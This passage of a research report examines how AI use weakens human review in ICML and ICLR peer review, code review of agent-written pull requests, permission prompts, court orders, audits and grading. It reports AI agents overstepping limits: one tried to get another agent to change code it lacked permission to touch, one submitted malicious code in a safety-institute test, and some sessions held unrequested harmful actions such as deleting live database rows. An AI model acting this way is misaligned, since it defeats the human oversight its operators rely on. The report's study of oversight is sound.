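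ICML ended up with three measures of AI use, and they disagree widely.

| Evidence | What it counts | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | Reviews containing both phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Survey | Reviewers who said they had used a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Pangram | Reviews by randomised reviewers not classified as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Part of the gap between 1.5% and 22.5% arises because the first is a share of reviews and the second is a share of people. The check caught 506 people, about 4.5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, so the share of people admitting use was about five times the share caught. The survey also counted any use, including polishing, and excluded the people already caught.

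The survey could be wrong in either direction. Only about 7% of reviewers answered it, and people who had won ICML's top award for reviewing were overrepresented. Kim, Deng and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for the award winners, which only raised the 22.5% to 23.3%. They could not correct for rule-breakers who ignored the survey or lied. Pangram's figure suggests there were quite a few such reviewers, although some of the text Pangram classified as partly AI-written may have been flagged because of grammar checkers, which the ban allowed.

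None of the three measures counts delegated reviews. A reviewer who gave a model the paper together with a complete set of critical notes could have triggered the hidden phrases without delegating the judgement. Reviewers therefore broke a promise about AI use in at least 795 reviews, but fewer than 795 may have been delegated.

### Lenient scores and compressed ones

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for effects of AI use in existing peer reviews, analysing more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They estimated how much of each review a model had written by comparing the review's vocabulary with samples of human and AI text, and counted a review as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%.

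The ICLR data don't clearly show that AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. Overall, these reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the remaining papers only 0.25 points higher. But most of this difference disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. The gaps were then 0.34 and 0.24 points, a difference that chance could explain.

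AI-assisted reviewers were still more lenient towards weak papers. Sharma and colleagues used the score from one human review to judge each paper's quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When that score was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviewers scored the paper about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviewers did. The gap was close to zero for medium and strong papers. AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones, so they received more of this leniency even without any favouritism towards them.

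Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who are in a hurry, or know little about the topic, may be both more lenient and more likely to use AI. The ICML experiment avoids that problem by randomising, and it found no leniency on average. The two results are still compatible, because an effect of a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, present in perhaps one review in eight, would have been much too small for that experiment to detect.

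To see what a model does on its own, Sharma and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write complete reviews of several hundred papers. It scored almost all of them between 6 and 7, regardless of quality, a pattern the researchers call rating compression. AI-assisted human reviewers also used a somewhat narrower range than unaided ones, but their scores still rose clearly with the quality of the paper. These reviewers may have overruled the model's scores, or used the model only to write up verdicts they had already reached.

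An invented example shows what is lost when scores are compressed. Suppose a conference receives 100 weak papers and 100 strong ones, and counts a score of 6 or more as a vote to accept. The human reviewer in the table uses the full scale. The model gives 60 of the weak papers a 6 and 40 a 7, and 45 of the strong papers a 6 and 55 a 7.

| Reviewer | Weak papers passed | Strong papers passed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
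|---|---|---|---|
| Human, pass mark 6 | 20 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Model, pass mark 6 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Model, pass mark 7 | 40 | 55 | 1.4 |

At the normal pass mark, the model's approval carries no information. Raising the mark to 7 recovers the little information in its scores. They contain so little because the scores for weak and strong papers overlap so much. A narrow range alone wouldn't make them uninformative, since a model that gave every weak paper a 6 and every strong one a 7 would separate them perfectly.

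An area chair can set a higher pass mark for a model's scores only if they know which scores came from the model. When reviewers hide that they used one, its scores go into the average with everyone else's. Suppose three reviewers would each give a weak paper a 3 and a strong one an 8, so the averages are five points apart. If one of them secretly submits a model's scores instead, a 6 for the weak paper and a 7 for the strong one, the gap shrinks to 3.7 points. If two do so, it shrinks to 2.3.

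Models newer than GPT-4o inflate scores less, but they still inflate them. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT-5 gave ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers, and its scores varied about half as much. But its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score for each paper, so it ranked the papers in a similar order, and an area chair who knew the scores were GPT-5's could correct for much of the inflation. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the inflation by giving the smaller GPT-5-mini a reference paper for every score. The model still overrated papers that people had scored low, but it came closer to human scores on strong papers.

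*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. All three used a narrower range of scores than people did. The OpenAI and Anthropic models scored rejected papers fairly close to how people did, which suggests that models' leniency is decreasing faster than their range of scores is widening. None reproduced the difference in human scores between ordinary accepted papers and the few the conference chose for talks.

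These studies measure AI reviewers against inconsistent human verdicts. Even so, they suggest that the models' scores may not be as good as their individual criticisms, which scientists rated well in Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, found a similar weakness in the text of reviews. Human reviewers' criticisms were more severe for papers that the conference later rejected, while the models' criticisms differed little between rejected and accepted papers.

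Area chairs could filter out uninformative reviews, but many of them use AI too. In the ICML survey, 47% of the area chairs who responded had used a model for their duties. Of those who described their use, nearly half had used it to combine the views of several reviewers. Sharma and colleagues estimated that up to 49% of the area chairs' reports at ICLR 2025 contained substantial AI text. They also found that, among papers with the same reviewer scores, those with AI-assisted reports were somewhat more likely to be accepted. Their estimate implies an increase from 50% to about 55% for a borderline paper.

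However, the area chairs do not seem to have been copying a model's decisions. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o other people's reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, it accepted 19% of the papers, whereas the area chairs had accepted 47%. GPT-4o was much stricter than the area chairs at this task, although it had been too generous as a reviewer.

### ICLR 2026 and the limits of text detectors

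The most widely quoted figure on AI in peer review comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews. Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference were fully AI-generated and that more than half of all reviews involved some AI use. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector that produced these figures. As a control, Emi ran the detector on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classified none as fully AI-generated.

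Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. Emi concluded that reviewers were outsourcing their judgement, because people who only polished their own opinions should score papers like everyone else. That is possible, but more lenient reviewers may also use AI more. Other comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't have the same weakness.

The 2022 control supports the claim that Pangram rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI writing. Reviews that combine human and AI work are harder to classify. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 50,156 reviews. They started with human reviews written in 2017 or earlier, then had models polish them, expand their main points into full reviews, or write new reviews of the same papers from scratch.

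Pangram and its competitor GPTZero were the best of the five. On the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram performed as follows.

| How the review came about | Classified as fully AI-written |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and basic instructions | 97.0% |

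If reviewers had used a model to polish all of the roughly 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025, a 3% error rate would have led to about 2,250 false accusations. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that allows polishing but bans AI-generated reviews.

The third row shows a different problem with the 21% figure. A reviewer who reads a paper, notes six objections and has a model turn them into prose breaks many conferences' rules but has still judged the paper. Pangram would usually classify that review the same way as one pasted straight from a chatbot. The 21% may therefore be a fair estimate of how often a model wrote the text but considerably overestimate how often a model judged the paper.

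*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) tries to test more directly whether a review's judgements came from AI. Besides analysing the wording, the detector breaks a review into separate claims and measures how closely they match those in several AI reviews of the same paper. The method relies on different models making similar criticisms, an overlap that Kim, Yoon and colleagues also found. Polishing changes a review's wording but mostly keeps its claims, and in tests the detector misclassified fewer than 3.5% of polished human reviews as fully AI-generated.

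On reviews from about 600 papers at ICLR 2026, Pangram's detector and Sem-Detect gave very different answers.

| Classification | Pangram | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Human review edited by AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human-written | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows how many of these reviews were actually AI-generated. Sem-Detect's 5% could be too low, since it missed about a third of AI-generated reviews from models that were not in its training data. The 5% could also include some polished human reviews. If reviewers' own ideas become more like a model's, or models' ideas become more varied, comparing claims will work less well. Duarte and colleagues recommend using their detector as one signal among several.

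ICLR took a similar view of detectors. It allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. In its first response to the outcry, ICLR promised penalties for very poor reviews, such as those with false claims or invented references, and said it would use detectors only to select reviews for people to check. According to ICLR's later retrospective, the organisers ran two detectors on all reviews and alerted area chairs only when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs considered that result when deciding whether to report the review as low-quality.

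ICML punished reviewers for breaking a promise, even if the review was excellent, and needed near-certain proof for each accusation. ICLR was more concerned with bad reviews, so a less certain detector was good enough as long as a person then read the review. A competent review written by a model could get through ICLR's process, and readers would still take it for the reviewer's own opinion unless the reviewer had disclosed the AI's role.

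## Field data on code review and agent approvals

Code review platforms record who approved each change, when, and any comments they wrote. These records cover a very large amount of everyday work. They can show how often reviewers commented, and whether that changed once AI agents were producing most of the code.

### Silent approvals before coding agents

Reviewers were approving code without comment long before agents wrote any of it. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without comments. In a manual inspection, the researchers found that superficial reviews, which they called the "LGTM smell", were 3.5 times as common among comment-free reviews as among commented ones. If that ratio held across all the pull requests, about 87% of the superficial reviews were comment-free.

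A silent approval is therefore a warning sign, but the ratio doesn't measure how many silent reviewers had read the code carefully. Code authors also tended to add more commits after approval when the review had no comments, so even a careful reviewer may not have seen all the merged code.

Graphite, which sells code review software, found a similar pattern in pull requests merged since January 2023 (*65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review*). Reviewers approved 46% without comment and another 19% with a word or two, most often "LGTM" or a thumbs-up. In 8.4% of merged pull requests, several people approved and none commented.

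It is less clear how much damage this did. The LGTM study found no significant difference in how often teams reopened issues after reviews with and without comments. But teams usually reopen an issue because a change failed to fix the original problem, so this measure probably misses most new faults the change introduces. Doğan, however, summarises work by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, where code with low review participation was more likely to have defects after release. Thompson and Wagner found a similar association across 3,126 GitHub projects. Teams that review thoroughly probably also test thoroughly, so neither result proves that reviewing prevented defects.

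### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business software company before and after June 2025, when its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no spending limit on AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

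The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
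| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company now had 310 pull requests for every 100 it had before, so the falling percentages don't mean that people reviewed less code in total. Combining the percentages with this increase gives a rough picture of what happened to the pull requests.

| What people did | Before, out of 100 | April 2026, out of 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
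| Approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

Commented reviews grew by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had time for the same few real discussions a month, and when more changes arrived, they approved the rest silently or left them to the AI.

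These data don't show whether the silent approvals became less careful. But a reviewer with twice as many changes to approve, most of them larger than before, had less time for each unless they spent more hours reviewing.

Changes in waiting times also suggest that careful review was the bottleneck. The slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, about 114 hours at the peak, and still about 73 hours in 2026. The same measure for all merged changes peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. It fell because more changes were merged without human comments, including some that the company began sending through AI review and automatic approval late in the study, and not because reviewers had become faster.

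When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes. People were about equally likely to review both kinds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds. Neither study suggests that people review AI-written code less thoroughly than other code. The decline at this company seems to have affected both kinds.

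These data come from one company with an unusually strong push towards AI, so the shift may have been smaller elsewhere. AI reviewers were also improving over the same months, so the timing can't prove that the mandate caused the shift.

### Why steady revert rates prove little

The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise for individual developers after they adopted AI. One would expect more reverts if thinner review had let many more faults through. He et al. take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they do not rule out a slower decline.

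The researchers estimated that by April 2026, AI use had raised the number of reverts per developer to 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests had risen to 1.8 times. The company was therefore undoing more changes than before, even though they made up a smaller share of its output.

Somebody also has to notice a fault, and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it, before the fault leads to a revert. Repairs may have become more attractive now that an agent can write one in minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these pull requests fixed old faults or new ones.

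The researchers checked whether authors had to fix their AI-written changes afterward. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, an author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the author was also almost five points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes reflect a busy author more than a faulty change. The check is reasonable, but it misses faults that someone else fixed. It also misses faults that took more than two weeks to surface, the longest period the researchers examined, and a security hole could stay unnoticed for years.

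Even a perfect count of faults wouldn't show how much the human approvals were worth. Quality could hold steady because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because people had never caught much. The second explanation is plausible because reviews at Microsoft were earlier found to rarely uncover deep logic errors.

### Comments from human accounts

To separate people from bots, He and colleagues looked at account names, email addresses and patterns of behaviour, such as repeating the same text. They also excluded reviews that matched an automated tool's template. A developer who pastes in a chatbot's answer would pass these tests, because the account belongs to a real person and the text is different each time. The study would therefore count the chatbot's review as a human review with a written comment.

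The 21% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on how often people wrote their own comments. The same problem affects the 9% difference in comments, since reviewers might be more willing to use a chatbot on code that a chatbot wrote. The approvals that an agent submitted through Manji's account at Bashi AI would probably have counted as human too.

The filters could also mistake a person for a bot. One sign of a bot was a large number of reviews with no text, so a person who approved everything without comment would look much like a bot. The researchers settled borderline cases by hand.

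Public data have the same weakness. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found automated reviewers using ordinary user accounts on GitHub and removed more than 1,100 of their comments. They identified these accounts by their bot-like names and repeated posts, a method that would miss someone who occasionally pastes in a chatbot's opinion.

### Agent-written changes on GitHub

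Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review for 61%, reviews only by AI agents for 23%, and visible human participation in the remaining 16%.

That 16% seems to depend more on the projects than on who wrote the code. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was visible in 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. Duma and colleagues also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. Their figures are therefore more comparable to the 21% in the mandate study than to the 68%.

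Human comments did differ between agent-written and human-written changes. About 26% of human comments on agent-written changes in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Such an instruction shows that somebody was following the work, but it may only repeat what an automatic test had already reported. Measuring oversight by counting human comments would give it the same weight as a criticism of the design.

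Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked more closely at what review changed. They read 717 pull requests from a set of 9,799 closed, agent-written ones with at least one human comment. Of the 364 that were merged, 79% showed no visible revision in response to review. In 15%, the agent revised its work after feedback or a reviewer changed the code directly. The rest were unclear.

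These proportions varied widely between agents. One of 167 merged pull requests by OpenAI's Codex showed that kind of human involvement, compared with 29 of 49 by GitHub's Copilot. Peralta and colleagues suspect that the difference partly reflects the habits of the projects that use each agent. A merge without revisions may also mean that the code was good, or that the person who requested it had inspected it before the agent submitted it.

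Projects rejected 37% of the 9,799 pull requests, so approval was not automatic. But many rejections had nothing to do with faults in the code. Among the 353 rejected pull requests that the researchers read, 36% had a visible technical failure, 31% had been closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason. If the sample is typical, projects rejected only about 13% of all pull requests for a visible technical failure. Some of the unexplained rejections may also have been for faults that reviewers found but did not record.

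### Plans and permission prompts

In the Anthropic usage data mentioned earlier, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic's older post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. If Anthropic measured both figures the same way, the share of requests that users reject has fallen from 7% to 3%, either because the agent now proposes better commands or because people pay less attention.

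Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

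A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. In both cases, users approve commands before the agent has generated them. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear, so people examine an even smaller share of the agent's actions than that figure suggests.

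The right rejection rates for plans and commands may be very different, so the gap between 39% and 3% is not a reliable measure of how carefully people look. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer might refuse fewer than 3% of them. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, is better evidence of inattention. Anthropic has not reported a similar test with faults planted in plans.

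Still, someone who turns down two plans in five is very probably reading them. A plan usually describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, and the user is the best judge of whether it is the right work. In terms of the earlier inequality, the user has a high chance of finding something to change and a personal stake in finding it, since they will have to live with the result. A permission prompt interrupts that work so the user can approve one technical command, which is usually harmless.

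People therefore seem to examine what the agent is going to do much more than how it does it. That is a sensible use of limited attention, since the AI reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment often failed on the faults that depended on what somebody wanted. But an agent can still carry out a good plan badly. Someone who has carefully approved a plan to tidy up old files has not checked which files the agent's delete command will remove.

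Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions in auto mode, where an automated check decides instead of the user. However, users choose their own mode and may choose different modes for different work. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode.

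### How Anthropic reviews its own code

Anthropic has described its own code review in several posts, which also promote the tools it uses. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. The share of its pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it set teams of AI agents to review nearly every one.

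The mandate study would not have counted this increase, because it excluded comments by AI reviewers. An author who wants to find bugs may get more from the additional comments than from the missing human ones. Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but engineers may not bother to mark findings they ignore. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it themselves.

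In that March 2026 post, Anthropic described approval itself as "still a human call". *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, a later account by Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, describes a larger role for automation. Clinton writes that Claude now produces about 80% of merged code. The company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical parts. AI agents can review and approve changes to other code. The system logs each automated approval with its reasoning, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton also describes engineers as "owning final approval", which seems to mean that they are responsible for the outcome, at least for code that Claude both reviews and merges.

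Even where a person still reviews a change, they may check only some aspects of it. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes how the team behind Claude Code reviews most pull requests. The human reviewer skims for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumes that AI agents have made sure the code works. The author remains responsible for the change after release and is not supposed to rely on colleagues to find mistakes. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, July 2026) reports that an AI agent was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. Everyone on the team knows that a colleague's approval is some evidence about the design but very little about correctness.

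Anthropic's arrangement is close to what Monperrus recommended, and it avoids the worst problem with secretly delegated reviews, because the log names the AI as the approver. Its weak point is that the agents may not be independent. Clinton says that narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots". Different instructions probably reduce the overlap, but two reviews by the same model found many of the same errors in Song's experiment, so narrower tasks are unlikely to remove it entirely. Clinton also estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site.

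Clinton's second example is the software company Intercom, which automatically approves 19% of its pull requests. It doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, so automatic approval evidently didn't cause a disaster there. But a sensible company starts with its safest changes, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen if the other 81% were approved automatically too.

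### When a person did stop the change

Human approval has sometimes worked as intended. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that could diagnose faults but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent on the company's chat system to make the fix. A human reviewer caught the attempt.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that in July 2026 a human maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted to an open-source project during one of the institute's tests. According to Reuters (2026), a student, not the maintainer, raised the alarm and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to confirm the suspicion before the maintainer rejected the code.

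Cases like these can't supply a catch rate, because nobody knows how many similar changes reviewers approved without noticing anything wrong.

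## Surveys, documented cases and the rules on who must check

Code review records rarely show whether a comment posted under someone's name came from a chatbot. But researchers can survey workers anonymously, and many admit to hiding their use of AI. In a few cases, courts, companies or journalists have investigated how a particular sign-off was produced.

### What workers admit

The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran it with partial funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. They used online panels and, in most countries, matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender and region. About two-thirds of the respondents had jobs. Each country supplied between 1,001 and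 1,098 people, so Estonia had about as many respondents as India, and the overall percentages reflect the average country more than the average worker.

The questions about misuse began "At your work, how often have you" and offered answers from "never" to "very often". 57% of employees admitted that they had presented AI-generated content as their own or avoided revealing that they had used AI. Almost half of those who use AI had broken their organisation's rules on it. The figure is 44% in an article by the survey's researchers that Stuff republished.

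These percentages seem to include everyone who did not answer "never". For example, the 66% who had relied on AI output without evaluating it include 24% of respondents who had done so only "rarely" and 42% who had done so at least "sometimes". The 57% probably also includes people who forgot to mention a chatbot just once.

Neither question about concealment mentioned reviews or approvals, so a manager who had a chatbot tidy up an email and didn't say so could truthfully answer yes. The 57% is therefore not an estimate of how many sign-offs people delegate to AI. The 66% is more relevant, because delegating a review means accepting an AI's output without checking it. But it would also include an employee who let a chatbot choose the restaurant for a client dinner.

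Misuse, such as uploading company data to public AI tools, was most common where employees said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), followed by those with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. The comparison can't establish that, because a company may have introduced a ban in response to existing misuse, and any use at all breaks a ban. It does show that an organisation can't infer from its policy how its staff use AI.

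The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may still have under-reported behaviour that makes them look bad. Results also vary greatly between surveys. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten UK workers had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by PagerDuty, a software company, in which 66% of office professionals had used AI tools for work even though they thought the tools were not permitted. Office professionals have more use for a chatbot than workers such as bus drivers, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

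The ICML survey of peer reviewers had a low response rate, but it is better evidence about sign-offs because its questions were about a specific kind of review and a rule the respondents had agreed to follow. No survey of similar quality seems to exist for auditors or for developers who approve colleagues' code.

### Orders and affidavits that nobody checked

People were signing legal documents in bulk without reading them long before language models existed. In many US states, a lender that wants to repossess a home must give the court a sworn statement in which an employee confirms personal knowledge of the debt. After the 2008 financial crisis, it emerged that mortgage companies had employees sign huge numbers of these statements without checking the records, which became known as robo-signing. In 2012, the federal government and 49 states reached a $25 billion settlement with the five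 largest mortgage servicers over this and other abuses. It required the companies to make sure that whoever signed such a statement had reviewed the evidence for it.

The people who signed those statements were plainly rubber stamps, but two US court orders from the summer of 2025 are harder to classify. On 30 June, an opinion by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey appeared on the docket, the court's official record of a case. In it, he refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a drug company. On 22 July, the company's lawyers sent him a list of errors in the opinion. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the federal courts, wrote to Neals asking for an explanation. His letter (Grassley, 2025) listed quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and cases whose outcomes the opinion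 had misstated.

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The state asked for corrections, and a new version replaced the order three days later. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two orders included misquoted state law and references to people who had nothing to do with the case.

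Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order from public information in the case. Both judges said their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but these drafts had reached the docket without it. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight".

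It is unclear whether either judge approved a draft unread or whether someone filed the wrong document. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the judges signed the final rulings in both cases, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* later described the orders as ones "that the judges approved". The judges called them early drafts that should never have been docketed, and neither letter states whether the judge had read the draft. As far as anyone has reported, neither case was a delegated review. AI helped produce the work, and the check that should have followed did not take place.

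In both cases, the opposing side's lawyers found the errors. They had a client to defend, so they had a far larger personal stake in finding faults than most reviewers do. Few code changes are read by someone with that much at stake. Even so, the New Jersey opinion stood for about three weeks before the lawyers' letter arrived. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals filed a corrected opinion in late August and again declined to dismiss the suit. The result may have been right, but another lawyer who relied on the first opinion's citations would still have been misled.

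Judge Neals has since put in writing his ban on generative AI for research and drafting, which had previously been spoken. A written rule would help if the intern had misunderstood the spoken one, but the intern had also broken the law school's policy. Judge Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and someone must print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. The printing requirement is a better remedy for invented cases, because they won't be in Westlaw. Misquotations could still get through if nobody reads the printouts.

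The office that administers the federal courts told Grassley that judges are accountable for all the work they do using AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Yet both judges' letters mention action over the junior person's conduct, and neither mentions a penalty for the judge. Grassley also asked the judges to put the original orders back on the docket. Wingate refused, partly so that nobody would cite a flawed order. A copy of the original remains in the file as an exhibit to a motion, but anyone who reads only the replacement order will not see what went wrong.

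### The allegations against Delve

At Bashi AI, the company in Manji's study, the auditor would have relied on approvals that an agent had submitted. The dispute over Delve, a startup that sells software to help companies pass security audits, is about the next stage, the auditor's own sign-off. Delve's accusers claim that auditors signed conclusions Delve had written.

Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that in March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve of fabricating evidence of security controls and producing identical audit reports for different clients. According to The American Bazaar, DeepDelver also claimed that nearly all of Delve's clients used one of two audit firms, which rubber-stamped reports that Delve had generated. If Delve did write the auditor's tests and conclusions before any independent review, it was examining work it had helped set up. According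 to McKenzie's *Delve into compliance theatre*, hundreds of reports are in dispute.

Delve denies the allegations. It says the posts mix fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. It points to more than 600 automated tests on its platform and says that every compliance platform uses policy templates. It also says that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports and opinions, according to AIChief's *Delve accused of fake compliance deception*.

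That last reply identifies who signed the reports, but DeepDelver's complaint is that the signers had not examined anything. Both statements could be true. To settle the matter, someone would need the auditors' working papers, showing what they tested, when, and whether they ever disagreed with the draft.

Several customers, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to competitors. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, also cut ties with it, as Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports. These decisions show that the accusations damaged confidence in Delve, but they don't establish fraud. A customer might leave simply because its own clients no longer accepted the reports.

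### Graders who passed the work to an AI

Among these cases, the clearest examples of people delegating their judgement to AI come from AI development. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts and grade its models' answers. *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) cites a September report by the news site 404 Media that several of the company's contractors had been fired for using AI to do this grading.

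A submitted grade is a small sign-off, and OpenAI was paying for a person's opinion. If the contractors submitted an AI's grade instead, the harm differs from that in the court cases. The grade might have been sensible, but a company that trains a model on it believes the model is learning what people prefer. The report covers several people, so it does not show how common the practice is among contractors who were not caught.

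### What a financial auditor has to show

Financial audit has dealt with this problem for longer than software has, because audit partners have always signed largely based on other people's work. US standards allow this but make the partner responsible for the whole audit and for supervising the staff who carry it out. A second, suitably qualified reviewer from outside the team must evaluate the team's main judgements and conclusions, and the firm may not release its report until that reviewer agrees.

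The standards also require the audit file to record who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when each of them did so. The file must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what it found and how it reached its conclusions. This requires far more than a name beside an "approve" button. The list of contents in *Auditing Standards*, from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), also includes a standard on omitted procedures that come to light after the date of the report.

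PCAOB inspectors review a selection of these files after the auditors have signed. PCAOB (2026), its report on the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, has a section headed "Audits with Unsupported Opinions". It covers audits in which the inspectors believe the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it issued it. The accounts may still be correct. The inspectors therefore judge the quality of the check separately from the outcome, whereas a software company that counts how often it had to undo a change measures only the outcome.

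AI makes the files harder to interpret. A file can name the person who reviewed a set of contracts and describe the findings in detail, but a model can write that description as easily as it writes code review comments. An inspector can catch a reviewer whose conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but if a model did the work and did it well, the inspector may have no reason to ask whether the named person did any of it.

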